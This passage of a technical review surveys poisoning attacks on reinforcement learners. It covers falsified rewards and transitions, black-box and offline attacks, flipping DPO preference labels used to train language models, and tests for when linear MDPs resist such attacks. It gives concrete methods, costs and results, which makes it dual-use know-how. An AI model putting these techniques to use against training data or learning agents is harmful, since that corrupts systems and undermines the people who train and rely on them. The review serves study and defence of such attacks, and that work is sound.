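| Move in A, stay in B | 5% | 0.95 |
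| Stay in A, move in B | 95% | 0.95 |
| Always move | 50% | 0 |

The target policy has to earn at least $\varepsilon$ more per step than every other policy. Checking every policy is infeasible in larger problems, since 100 states and two actions already give about $10^{30}$ policies. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to check only the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state, and in this example there are 100 of them.

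The proof starts from the fact that a target policy with a higher average reward than all its neighbours is the only optimal policy. Any policy that differs from the target in several states therefore has at least one state where switching to the target action raises its average reward. Switching one state after another in this way eventually produces a neighbour of the target that earns at least as much as the original policy. So if the target earns at least $\varepsilon$ more than each of its neighbours, it earns at least $\varepsilon$ more than every other policy.

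### What the false rewards cost

Write $\pi_{s,a}$ for the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and otherwise follows the target. The size of the attack depends on

$$\chi(s,a)=\left[\frac{\rho^{\pi_{s,a}}-\rho^{\pi^\dagger}+\varepsilon}{\mu^{\pi_{s,a}}(s)}\right]_+ .$$

The numerator is how much the neighbour's average reward must fall. Changing the reward for $a$ affects the neighbour only while it is in $s$, so the attacker divides by the share of time the neighbour spends there.

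Suppose the target policy in the two-state example is to move in A and stay in B, with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The neighbouring policy "always stay" earns 1, compared with the target's 0.95, and spends half its time in A. This gives $\chi=(1-0.95+0.1)/0.5=0.3$, so the attacker lowers the reward for staying in A from 1 to 0.7. Always staying then earns 0.85, exactly 0.1 less than the target. The other neighbour, "always move", already earns at least 0.1 less than the target.

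Subtracting $\chi$ from the rewards always works, which shows that every target policy is feasible and gives an upper bound on the cost of the best attack. The lower bound adapts the proof of Ma and colleagues:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\max_{s,a}\chi(s,a)\ \le\ \text{cost}\ \le\ \lVert\chi\rVert_p .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs. It takes the place of $1-\gamma$ in the batch bound. Discounting makes distant consequences fade. Without discounting, they fade only because different choices can lead to the same states. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the lower and upper bounds on the largest change are 0.015 and 0.3. The true minimum is 0.15, which the attacker reaches by lowering the reward for staying in A by 0.15 and raising both rewards of the target policy by the same amount.

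### From planning to online learning

Against an online learner, the attack with changes of 0.15 no longer requires the smallest total change. It alters the rewards for the target's own actions, so the attacker must keep changing rewards after the agent has learned the target policy, for a total of about 1,500 over 10,000 steps. The attack that changes only the reward for staying in A, by 0.3, requires no changes while the agent follows the target. If the agent deviates 300 times, the total is at most 90. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the rewards for target actions alone when the agent learns online. Subtracting $\chi$ is then the best attack under any norm. Jun and colleagues had lowered only the rewards of a bandit's non-target arms for the same reason.

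The guarantee covers no-regret learners, whose average shortfall against the best policy goes to zero. Every deviation from the target costs the learner something in the poisoned environment, so a learner with a small total regret can't deviate often. The expected number of deviations in $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{regret after }T\text{ steps}]+2\lVert V\rVert_\infty\Big),$$

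where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target, and $\lVert V\rVert_\infty$ measures how much the starting state can matter. The better the learner is at its job, the sooner it adopts the attacker's policy.

For a specific algorithm, the bound can be uninformative for a long time. UCRL, a standard no-regret learner, plans in the most favourable environment consistent with its data. The usual bound on its regret is $34\,D\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\log(T/p)}$, where $D$ is the longest expected travel time between any two states when taking the fastest route, and $p$ is the chance that the bound fails. In the two-state example with $p=0.05$, the resulting bound on deviations exceeds the total number of steps, $T$, until $T$ reaches nearly five million. Both results are worst-case limits, and the attack may succeed much sooner against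 a real learner.

### Poisoning the transitions

In inventory management, an example from Rakhsha and colleagues, a market participant can alter the environment's dynamics by influencing supply and demand, which determine the next state. One reviewer on the NeurIPS (2019) site, however, praised the batch attack's setting as realistic because the attacker alters rewards instead of dynamics.

False transitions are less powerful than false rewards. In the two-state example, staying earns 1 in either state, and no action earns more. An agent that always stays therefore averages 1 whatever the transitions are, so changing them can't make another policy better. More generally, every policy's average lies between the smallest and largest reward, so transition poisoning can't create a margin larger than the difference between them.

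Attacking the transitions can work if some states are better than others. Suppose every step in B gives a reward of 1 and every step in A gives 0, whatever the agent does. The agent should move in A and stay in B, for an average reward of 0.95. The attacker wants it to stay in both, which averages 0.5. To make staying in both better by a margin of 0.1, the attacker makes moving from A succeed only 3.3% of the time instead of 95%. The agent learns that trying to leave A is worse than waiting for a random slip. A reward attack that left the rewards for the target actions unchanged would have to lower the reward for moving from A by 11, because an agent that moves out of A spends only 5% of its time there. But the transition attack can't reach a margin of 0.5 without changing the target actions' own transitions, because the average reward for moving in A and staying in B never drops below 0.

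In the general construction, the attacker likewise finds the state with the lowest value under the target policy and redirects unwanted actions towards it. This is certain to work if the target action's immediate reward plus the value of what follows exceeds the unwanted action's reward plus the value of that worst state by a sufficient margin. The required margin grows with $\varepsilon$ and with the longest travel time between states under the target policy. The attacker must also keep at least a fraction $\delta$ of every original transition probability, so that all states remain reachable.

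Finding the cheapest false transitions is difficult because they change how much time each policy spends in each state. The optimisation then multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown shares of time, and the problem is no longer convex. If the attacker leaves the target's transitions alone, the difficulty disappears. A neighbour that departs from the target in $s$ follows the target everywhere else, so the expected time it takes to return to $s$ from any other state is already known. The inverse of its share of time in $s$ is therefore a linear function of the false probabilities:

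$$\frac{1}{\mu^{\pi_{s,a}}(s)}=1+\sum_{s'\ne s}P(s'|s,a)\,T(s',s),$$

where $T(s',s)$ is the travel time from $s'$ to $s$ under the target policy. The problem splits into one small convex program for each unwanted action. For the unrestricted problem, Rakhsha and colleagues try many random changes to the target's transitions, solve the easier problem after each, and keep the cheapest result, which need not be optimal.

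Their lower bound on the cost of transition poisoning is nearly uninformative in practice because it contains the factor $\delta\alpha/2$. They set $\delta$ to 0.0001 in their simulations, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the factor is five millionths.

An attacker can also intercept the agent's actions instead of changing the environment. The MPI-SWS tutorial describes a version in which the attacker replaces every unwanted action with the worst one available, judged by its value under the target policy. The agent doesn't detect the swap, so it attributes the result to the action it chose. A no-regret learner again deviates from the target policy only rarely. The method fails if the target action is already the worst one in some state, so it can't teach the agent to move in the two-state example.

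### The simulations

Rakhsha and colleagues mainly tested their attacks on a chain of four states with two actions, left and right. An action works as intended with probability 0.9, and otherwise the next state is random. Two states give a reward of 0.5, one gives −0.5, and the experimenters varied the fourth state's reward between −5 and 5. The target policy was to go right in every state. Reward poisoning succeeded at every margin from 0 to 1, though larger margins required larger changes, while transition poisoning became infeasible above 0.85. When the agent planned offline, attacks that could also alter the rewards or transitions of the target policy's own actions often needed much smaller changes.

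The online tests used a fourth reward of −2.5 and a margin of 0.1, and averaged 20 runs of UCRL. The learner came to follow the target policy whether the attacker falsified rewards or transitions, and the average attack cost fell towards zero if the attacker left the target actions unaltered. A nine-state navigation task showed the same pattern. Leaving the target actions unaltered also cut the time needed to compute false transitions for the 100-state chain from 157 seconds to 1.2 seconds.

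A longer treatment, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together and adds learners that discount. The attacker sets a price $C_r$ for changing a reward by 1 and a price $C_p$ for each unit of change in the probabilities. Shifting probability $q$ from a good next state to the worst one changes two probabilities and so costs $2qC_p$. It lowers the action's value by $\gamma q$ times the difference between the two states' values. Changing transitions is therefore the better buy when

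$$\gamma\,C_r\,(V_{\text{good}}-V_{\text{worst}})>2\,C_p.$$

This holds whenever the two states' values differ by more than about 0.67, given the experiments' weights of $C_r=3$ and $C_p=1$ and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$. The joint attack often needed much less manipulation, weighted by $C_r$ and $C_p$, than either attack alone, but it took the longest to compute, at 273 seconds for 100 states. For the discounting learner on the four-state chain, transition poisoning alone was infeasible at margins above 0.75.

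Rakhsha and colleagues also attacked a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0.99, again without using any knowledge of its algorithm. The agent learned to follow the target policy, but the share of steps on which it deviated levelled off instead of falling towards zero as it did for UCRL. The agent explored at a constant rate of 0.001, and with two actions, half of its random choices go against the target, so it always deviates on about 0.05% of steps. Each deviation adds to the attack's cost, so the average cost levelled off too.

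### Knowing the objective

The attacker needs to know what the algorithm maximises, but not which algorithm it is. The attack that lowers the reward for staying in A to 0.7 was calculated for a learner that maximises average reward. For a learner with discount factor $\gamma$, moving from A is better than staying there by $0.9\gamma-0.7$, so the attack works if $\gamma$ is above 0.78 and fails if it is lower. To work on learners with any discount factor, the attack has to lower the reward for staying in A below 0, a cut of more than 1 instead of 0.3.

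Rakhsha and colleagues didn't test such a mismatch in their simulations. They calculated one set of attacks for UCRL's average reward and another for the Q-learning agent's discounted reward. They also acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiments which types of learning algorithm are most vulnerable.

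## Can an attack work without knowing the learner or the environment?

The 2020 attack on no-regret learners does not depend on the learner's algorithm, but the attacker must know the environment's rewards and transition probabilities. Later designs dropped that assumption and several others, though each still relied on at least one.

### Mapping the environment with the first learners

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presented U2, an attack that starts with no knowledge of the rewards, the transitions or the learning algorithm. The attacker observes every state, action and reward, but can change only the rewards. It faces a sequence of $L$ learners, each spending $T$ steps in the same environment, as a series of autopilots or personal assistants might. It can therefore gather data from the first few learners and then attack the rest.

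During this exploration phase, the attacker replaces every reward with a fair coin flip worth 0 or 1. All policies are then equally good, but a learner has to try the actions to rule out the possibility that one of them gives a reward of 1 slightly more often than the others. It takes on the order of 100 flips to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, and on the order of 10,000 to distinguish it from one that lands heads 51% of the time.

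The proof turns this into a contradiction. Suppose the learner rarely tries action $a$ in state $s$. Compare the coin-flip environment with two others that differ from it only in the reward for that action. In one, the reward is high enough that every nearly optimal policy takes the action. In the other, it is so low that none does. With so few tries, the learner sees much the same data in all three environments and makes the same choice, which must be wrong in one of the last two. A learner that reliably comes within $\alpha$ of the optimum in every environment therefore has to try every action often, and the number of tries that the proof guarantees grows roughly like $1/\alpha^2$. Better learners collect more data for the attacker. (The same trick has a harmless use. It turns any no-regret algorithm into one that explores in preparation for any later task, which answered a question that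 earlier work on exploration had left open.)

After exploring, the attacker proceeds as in the 2020 attack and lowers only the rewards for non-target actions. If it knew the environment, it would lower them by

$$\Delta^*(s,a)=\Big[Q(s,a)-V(s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\Big]_+ .$$

$Q$ and $V$ are values under the target policy, $\varepsilon$ is the margin, and $\mu(s)$ is the discounted share of time spent in $s$ by the policy that differs from the target only in $s$. The U2 attacker can only estimate $Q$, $V$ and $\mu$, each within a range of error, so it uses the highest $Q$, the lowest $V$ and the lowest $\mu$ consistent with the data. This makes the reduction large enough in every environment the attacker still considers possible.

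Exploration stops once this reduction is certain to exceed the ideal one by no more than $m$, an allowance that the attacker chooses. Rakhsha and colleagues define the cost per step as the size of the reward change, plus a penalty $\lambda$ whenever a learner departs from the target policy. With high probability, the average cost is at most

$$\frac{k_0}{L}\,c\;+\;\big(\lVert\Delta^*\rVert_\infty+\lambda+m\big)\,\frac{N}{T}.$$

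Here $k_0$ is a limit on the number of learners used for exploration, $c$ is a factor that grows very slowly with $T$, and $N$ is the maximum number of steps on which a learner departs from the target. Since $k_0$ grows only like $\log L$, the first term vanishes as the attacker meets more learners. The second term vanishes as each learner runs for longer. Without $m$, the second term is the bound for an attacker who knows the environment, so not knowing it adds the exploration phase and the allowance $m$ to the bound. This compares two upper bounds, and the actual value for the informed attack might be much lower than its bound.

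Exploration can require a very large amount of data. Consider an example with 1,000 learners, two states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, reward noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a 5% chance of failure. Even if $m$ is 1, as large as the whole range of rewards, the stopping rule requires at least 14.6 million observations of every action in every state. Rakhsha and colleagues note that an attacker who has already watched many learners can skip the exploration. The attacker would then also avoid giving many learners rewards set by coin flips, which their operators would probably notice.

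U2 also requires more knowledge than its description suggests. Its inputs include the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and a limit on the reward noise. As in the 2020 attack, the attacker must know the learner's objective, though not its algorithm. The proof also assumes a tabular environment in which every policy visits every state.

### Attacking learners that adjust probabilities

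Deep learners rarely have a no-regret guarantee, so U2's theorem does not cover them. Sun and colleagues designed their attack, VA2C-P, for deep policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, raising those of actions that led to high rewards. The attacker does not know the environment and cannot experiment in it. It intercepts each batch of experience before the learner trains on it, and can falsify the states, actions or rewards. It can falsify data in only a limited number of updates, so it has to decide when to attack as well as how.

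For each batch, the attacker prepares a false version and simulates the learner's update on both versions. A larger difference between the two resulting policies means the learner is more vulnerable at that moment. The attacker delivers the false batch only if the difference is high compared with those it has seen so far. For example, with 30 attacks left and 300 updates to go, the difference has to be in the top 10%.

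To prepare the false batch, the attacker looks for the change that most reduces the expected reward of the learner's next policy. It judges the reduction using its own estimate of the state values, which it trains on the genuine data. It looks only one update ahead, because the learner hasn't yet generated the later data.

All of this requires the attacker to simulate the learner's update, and so to know its algorithm. A white-box attacker copies the learner's weights. A black-box attacker does not have them, so it trains an imitation of the learner on the same data with the same algorithm. The simulation also takes a lot of computation. For complicated learners, the attacker slightly changes one reward at a time and simulates a whole update to see the effect, so a batch of 80 rewards takes 80 simulated updates for each round of improvement.

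Sun and colleagues tested four algorithms (vanilla policy gradient, A2C, ACKTR and PPO) on simulated control tasks from CartPole to the running robot HalfCheetah, with 10 runs each. They plot the lost reward as curves and give no percentages. VA2C-P lowered rewards more than random changes of the same size did, and in almost all cases more than a version that attacked at random times. Random changes sometimes helped the learner. The black-box version still worked, but less well.

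They also tried to impose a target policy, "always go right", on CartPole and LunarLander. VA2C-P raised the share of target actions by falsifying any of the three kinds of data. Behzadan and Munir's method of altering observations, adapted to these learners, mostly failed even with much larger changes. A deep Q-network takes the action it ranks highest, so a slight lead for the target action is enough, but a policy-gradient learner that gives the target action a probability of 51% still takes another action 49% of the time.

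### Working out the attack while it runs

Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) returned to tabular learners and target policies in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*. They started from Ma and colleagues' optimisation problem, which has the transition probabilities in its constraints. Their attacker doesn't know these probabilities, so it begins with a guess and adjusts the false rewards slightly after each batch of transitions, while the learner trains on the altered data.

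Enforcing the Bellman equation by penalising its squared error, a natural approach, makes the adjustment difficult. The gradient of the squared error multiplies two averages over the next state, so an unbiased estimate needs two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, but a running environment supplies only one. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the Q-values first and treating the rewards that produce them as the solution of an inner problem, which needs only single outcomes.

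Their attacker can also falsify the next state that the learner sees. With probability $\delta_{s,a}$, it replaces the real one with a random choice from the set $S'_{s,a}$ of states that action $a$ can reach from $s$. The learner then experiences

$$\bar P(s'|s,a)=(1-\delta_{s,a})\,P(s'|s,a)+\frac{\delta_{s,a}}{|S'_{s,a}|}\quad\text{for } s'\in S'_{s,a}.$$

The learner never sees an impossible move, but the attacker has to know which moves are possible. The attacker is also limited to blending the true probabilities with equal ones. This changes nothing in the example with states A and B, where every action has a single outcome, so the attack there depends entirely on the false rewards.

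The only test used a small maze in which the agent stays where it is with probability 0.7, whatever action it chooses. The reward was −1 for each step, −5 for undesirable cells, and 10 for the goal. The attacker wanted the agent to move down from one cell instead of right. Over five runs, a Q-learning agent came to prefer moving down by a margin of 1.0, as the attacker had specified. At each iteration, the experiment supplied one transition for every state and action, so the agent never had to find its way to remote states. Having to do so made non-adaptive attacks slow on the five-state chain. Li and colleagues left convergence to future work.

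U2 has an explicit stopping rule for exploration and a proof that exploration ends, although it has been criticised as heuristic on the grounds that it is hard to say when exploration should end. The practical difficulty is the amount of data the rule requires. The newer attack needs no separate exploration phase, but it offers no guarantee.

In the doctoral thesis *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu (2023) attacked learners by changing the training environment itself. In one test world, the attacker alters the elevation of the ground. Xu's first attack requires full knowledge of the environment, but the attacker learns a strategy on a substitute agent, and that strategy also misleads victims that use other algorithms. The second attack requires no knowledge of the victim or the environment, and it succeeded against tabular learners on a 6-by-6 grid and against DQN and PPO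 agents in LunarLander. It still assumes that the attacker has physical access to the settings that govern the environment. Li and colleagues object that the version of this attack published in 2022 gives no workable way to change those settings.

### Making good policies look bad

For stored datasets, the batch attack of Ma and colleagues requires a table and a learner that finds the best policy overall. Current offline learners use neural networks and are pessimistic, meaning that they avoid actions the dataset does not support. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built this pessimism into their description of the victim. They assume that the learner finds a policy $\hat\pi$ with

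$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi_\mu}J(\pi)-\delta,$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected discounted reward, $\Pi_\mu$ is the set of policies that the dataset supports, and $\delta$ is small. They assume nothing else about the algorithm.

If the attacker replaces the rewards, such a learner ends up within $\delta$ of the best supported policy under the false rewards. The learner must therefore learn a bad policy if the false rewards make some bad policy better than every good one by more than $\delta$. The attacker doesn't know the environment, so it can't compute the values of policies. It finds good and bad policies by running its own offline learning algorithm.

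In the policy contrast attack by Xu and colleagues, the attacker first trains on the dataset with the sign of every reward reversed, which yields a policy close to the worst that the data support. It then trains on the original rewards to get a good policy, sets the rewards for similar actions to a low value, and trains again to find a different good policy. In the experiments, it did this five times. Finally, the attacker returns to the original dataset and raises the reward for every recorded action that resembles the bad policy's choice, with larger increases for closer matches. It sets a low reward for actions that resemble those of any good policy. If an action resembles both, the attacker raises its reward.

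They tested it on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots, where a score of about 100 matches an expert. "Medium" data come from a mediocre policy, "medium-expert" data also include data from an expert policy, and "medium-replay" data record a mediocre policy's training. The attacker and the learner always used different algorithms. The table compares the attack with the most damaging of three others that had the same budget: random sign reversals and two attacks adapted from online learning.

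| Dataset | Learner | No attack | Policy contrast | Best other attack | All signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | TD3-BC | 91.0 | 76.2 | 81.3 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | TD3-BC | 105.9 | 82.1 | 88.2 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | IQL | 44.3 | 37.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D medium | CQL | 81.8 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
| Walker2D medium-replay | IQL | 80.2 | 31.9 | 37.5 | −0.2 |
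| Hopper medium-replay | CQL | 85.2 | 30.3 | 19.2 | 0.7 |

The policy contrast attack lowered scores by 11% to 64%. The total score fell by 32%, compared with 15% for random reversals and 18% and 26% for the two adapted attacks. Policy contrast caused the largest loss in four of the six cases. In the third case, one of the adapted attacks almost completely destroyed the policy, while policy contrast lowered the score by 15%. On the Walker2D medium data, even reversing every sign lowered the score by only 17%, probably because those data come from a single policy, so a pessimistic learner has little else to imitate.

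The attacker had a large budget, equal to the total change from reversing the signs of 30% of the rewards. Reversing a reward changes it by twice its size, so the total is about 60% of the sum of all absolute rewards. By the same measure, Ma and colleagues' sparse attacks on the mazes and the vehicle needed at most 3.1%, though the learner was known and the target policies were close to the original. Xu and colleagues' attack remained effective when they halved the cap on each change, and when they reduced the total budget to the equivalent of reversing 20% of the rewards.

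This attacker doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm, but it can only make the learner perform worse, not steer it toward a chosen policy. It also has to read the full dataset before changing it.

### Removing rare behaviour from the data

Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the rewards alone and falsified the recorded states and actions. Their attack goes after coverage, the degree to which the dataset contains what a good policy would do. A common measure of poor coverage is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a state and how often the dataset shows it:

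$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

The error in a learner's Q-values has an upper limit proportional to $C$, the ratio of how often the policy makes a choice to how often that choice appears in the data. Zhou and colleagues extend this ratio to sequences of $l$ steps and derive a limit proportional to $C^l$. For example, if the policy makes each of five successive choices twice as often as it appears in the data, the ratio for the whole sequence is $2^5=32$. Zhou and colleagues conclude that rare sequences are the weak point. However, the actual error can stay far below this upper limit, so only the experiments can show that the attack works.

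The attacker sorts the recorded state-action pairs into a few clusters (eight for the walking robot Walker2D) and cuts the data into sequences of five steps. Merging repeats gives each sequence a short pattern, such as "cluster 3, then 1, then 4". For the rarest patterns, the attacker tries many changes to the states and actions, none larger than 5% of the original values, and keeps the one that turns the sequence into the most common pattern. A stronger version first trains an agent on the clean data and clusters that agent's internal features instead of the raw numbers.

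Poisoning 1% of the data in this way produced the following average rewards over four learners: CQL, BEAR, BCQ and behaviour cloning.

| Task | Clean | Raw-data attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 2,203 | 285 (−87%) | 161 (−92%) |
| Hopper | 2,613 | 315 (−89%) | 199 (−93%) |
| HalfCheetah | 4,456 | 641 (−86%) | 527 (−88%) |
| CARLA (driving) | 283 | 92 (−68%) | 46 (−85%) |

These losses are much larger than those from the policy contrast attack, even though the changes are far smaller. Zhou and colleagues also ran the anomaly detector GradCon on the poisoned data, where it performed about as badly as on clean data. Deleting the rare sequences did less harm than disguising them as common ones.

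Some of the results are hard to explain. Behaviour cloning's reward in Hopper fell from 3,450 to 384, though one would expect small errors in 1% of the recorded actions to shift the result only slightly. An analysis of errors in Q-values doesn't apply here, because behaviour cloning only imitates the recorded actions. Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers with access to only 1% of the dataset, including some who poisoned 5% of the data. That 5% must be a share of the records the attacker could reach, which would be 1 record in 2,000 in the full dataset. The CQL learner's reward in Walker2D still fell from 3,132 to 856.

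### Universal over what?

U2 comes closest to a mathematically universal attack, because one theorem covers every learner in a defined class. The class includes the standard tabular no-regret algorithms, such as UCRL2 and UCBVI, but excludes Q-learning agents that explore at a fixed rate, because they keep departing from the target.

Xu and colleagues use "universal" in their title and also define a class of learners. They prove what false rewards must achieve to mislead every learner in that class, but they do not prove that the policy contrast attack achieves it. The evidence that the attack works on many learners is experimental. They poisoned one dataset, Hopper medium-expert, and trained four algorithms on it. All four did worse than on clean data, though AWAC's performance fell much less than the others'. In the other six results, each dataset was tested with only one learner.

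Zhou and colleagues infer from tests alone that their attack generalizes. They tested more combinations of learner and task, 16 in all, and also AWAC on Walker2D, where the loss was 85%. These results are good evidence about similar algorithms on similar data, but they can't rule out that an untested algorithm will resist the attack, which a theorem could do for the learners it covers.

Both theorems also require the learner to succeed under whatever rewards it receives, including random ones and ones the attacker made up, so the attacks are universal only over learners that do. Good performance on the real task is not enough. Suppose the designer of an agent for the two-state example knows that staying never earns less than moving, and builds in this rule. The agent performs perfectly in the real environment and ignores false rewards that contradict the rule. It belongs to neither theorem's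 class of learners, because it would fail in an environment where moving really earned more.

### Flipping human preferences

Developers of language models often train them on stored comparisons, in which a person has marked one of two responses to a prompt as better. In this form of offline learning, the label replaces the reward. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) examines how many labels an attacker must flip to impose a target policy. The learner uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without first estimating a reward function.

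They analyse log-linear policies, in which the probability of response $a$ to prompt $s$ is proportional to $\exp(\psi(s,a)^\top\theta)$. The features $\psi$ are fixed and training adjusts $\theta$. Write $o=1$ if the person preferred the first response and $o=-1$ otherwise, and $\Delta\psi$ for the difference between the two responses' features. The loss for one comparison is $-\log\sigma(oz)$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $z$ measures how much more the policy favours the first response than a reference policy does, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. The gradient of this loss is $-o\beta\,\sigma(-oz)\,\Delta\psi$. Flipping the label changes it to $o\beta\,\sigma(oz)\,\Delta\psi$, and since $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)=1$, the difference is

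$$o\beta\,\Delta\psi.$$

The current policy has dropped out. Each flip adds a fixed vector to the gradient, whatever the learner has learned so far.

Training ends where the gradient is zero. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy. Each flipped label adds a vector to this gradient, so the attacker needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to $-g^\dagger$. As in the batch attack, fixing the target first makes the conditions linear. But a label can only be flipped or left unchanged, while the batch attacker could change a reward by any amount, and this restriction makes the general problem NP-hard. If no feature vector is longer than 1, each flip adds a vector of length at most $2\beta$, so the attack needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips. For example, with $\beta=0.1$ and a gradient of length 2, it needs at least 10 flips.

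Yang and colleagues offer two ways to search for the flips. One uses lattice reduction, a technique for finding short combinations of vectors, and suits small sets of comparisons. The other is a greedy search that repeatedly picks the comparison whose vector lines up best with what remains of the target and subtracts that vector. If all the vectors have the same length and an exact solution with $K$ flips exists, the greedy search is guaranteed to find it when the absolute cosine between every pair of vectors is below $1/(2K-1)$. In a synthetic test, the largest absolute cosine was 0.197, so the guarantee covered up to three flips, though the search still found most of the correct flips when there were more.

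A test on real data used 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and an attack that flipped seven of them. Both methods identified exactly the right seven, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy method in about 0.0001 seconds. After retraining, the policy was at a distance of 0.224 from the clean policy and 0.012 from the target.

The seven flips were 14% of the labels. Yang and colleagues chose the flips first and defined the target as the policy those flips produce, so success was guaranteed to be possible, as it was for the vehicle controller of Ma and colleagues. The experiment shows that an attacker can quickly find the right labels to flip, but it doesn't show how many useful targets an attacker can reach. Their theory rules out some targets. For example, no attack with $K$ flips can reach its target exactly if $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$ exceeds $\sqrt K$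 times the largest singular value of the matrix of flip vectors.

The learner was a log-linear model, much simpler than a language model. In a general neural network, the effect of a flip depends on the current weights, so the attacker can't calculate it just once. This attacker also knows the dataset, the features, the reference policy and the constants in the loss. The attack applies the early method to a new kind of data and returns to the early assumption that the attacker knows exactly how the victim learns.

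## When do these attacks fail, and how can a learner defend itself?

An attacker who can write any reward for any state and action can impose any policy on a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state and action. The attacker can't always do this if the learner assumes that rewards follow a pattern. Suppose a shop's pricing agent chooses between a low, a medium and a high price, and fits a straight line to the profits it observes. A straight line never peaks in the middle, so no false profits can make this agent strictly prefer the medium price.

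Linear MDPs extend this idea to problems with many states. Each state-action pair has a known list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and the expected reward at step $h$ of an episode is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features, so the Q-values are too. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues worked out when such a problem is attackable. They call it attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of $T$ episodes, with a total attack cost that grows more slowly than $T$.

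### A test for cheap attacks

To keep the total cost low, the attacker has to leave alone the rewards that the agent receives while it follows the target policy. The test therefore looks for false reward parameters $\theta^\dagger$ that solve

$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon^*=\max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ & \varepsilon\\
\text{such that}\quad & Q^\dagger_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q^\dagger_h(s,a)+\varepsilon,\\
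& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta^\dagger_h=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h,\\
& \lVert\theta^\dagger_h\rVert_2\le\sqrt d,
\end{aligned}$$

where $Q^\dagger$ is the Q-function under the false rewards. The first two constraints apply only in states that the target policy can reach at step $h$, and the first covers every action $a$ other than the target's. The problem is attackable if and only if $\varepsilon^*>0$.

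The features determine whether the attack works. Suppose there is one state, one step and two actions, and the only feature is 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the other. With $\theta=0.6$, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.6. The second constraint fixes $\theta^\dagger$ at 0.6, so the target's reward stays 0.3 below the other action's and the attack fails. Now suppose each action has two features, $(0.5, 0)$ for the target and $(0.8, 0.6)$ for the other, with $\theta=(0.6, 0.2)$. The rewards are still 0.3 and 0.6, but the attack works because the attacker can change the second entry of $\theta$ to −0.8, which lowers the other action's reward to 0 without affecting the target's.

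When the margin $\varepsilon^*$ is positive, the proof reuses the argument by Rakhsha and colleagues that a no-regret learner rarely deviates from a target policy with a positive margin. For negative $\varepsilon^*$, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that one no-regret learner, LSVI-UCB, resists every attack that alters few rewards. LSVI-UCB fits linear Q-values by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty. If such an attack made it follow the target policy in nearly every episode, the few altered rewards would hardly affect its estimates along the target's path. Its fitted values would then yield a solution with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts $\varepsilon^*<0$.

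Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call problems that fail the test "intrinsically robust", but their proof shows only that at least one learner resists the attack. Other learners may not. For example, a pricing agent that kept a separate average for each price would be as easy to steer towards the medium price as any other bandit learner. An attacker may also succeed by altering the target's own rewards and making changes in every episode. The test also isn't designed for attacks on stored data, where the attacker changes each record once and has no reason to leave the target's rewards unchanged.

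They also designed an attack for someone who knows the features but not the rewards or transitions. For about $\sqrt T$ episodes, the attacker collects data while giving false rewards that make the target policy look best, and then mainly penalises other actions. Under a long list of conditions, the total cost grows like $T^{3/4}$. If the attacker can't confirm that this attack will work, another attack may still work.

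### The test on simulated robots

Few real tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues experimented on three simulated control tasks using CTRL, a method that learns features in which a task is approximately linear. The attacker wanted the running robot Half-Cheetah to run backwards, the car in MountainCar to climb the opposite hill, and the pendulum to stay at a right angle instead of upright. The researchers collected 100 learned versions that tested as vulnerable and 100 that tested as robust, and ran each for up to 20,000 episodes.

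| Task | Vulnerable versions where the attacker reached its goal | Robust versions where the attacker did not |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted the outcomes well, though attacks still succeeded against about one in ten robust versions. The failed attacks are weaker evidence than the successful ones, because both of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' attacks rely on solving programs of this kind. They were therefore likely to fail where the test had found no margin, and a different attack might have worked.

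The test could classify the same task as vulnerable or robust depending on which features CTRL learned, so its result applies to those features rather than to the robot. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues conclude that the test predicts attacks in the original environments, but acknowledge that the theory gives no guarantee there.

### Rewards between 0 and 1

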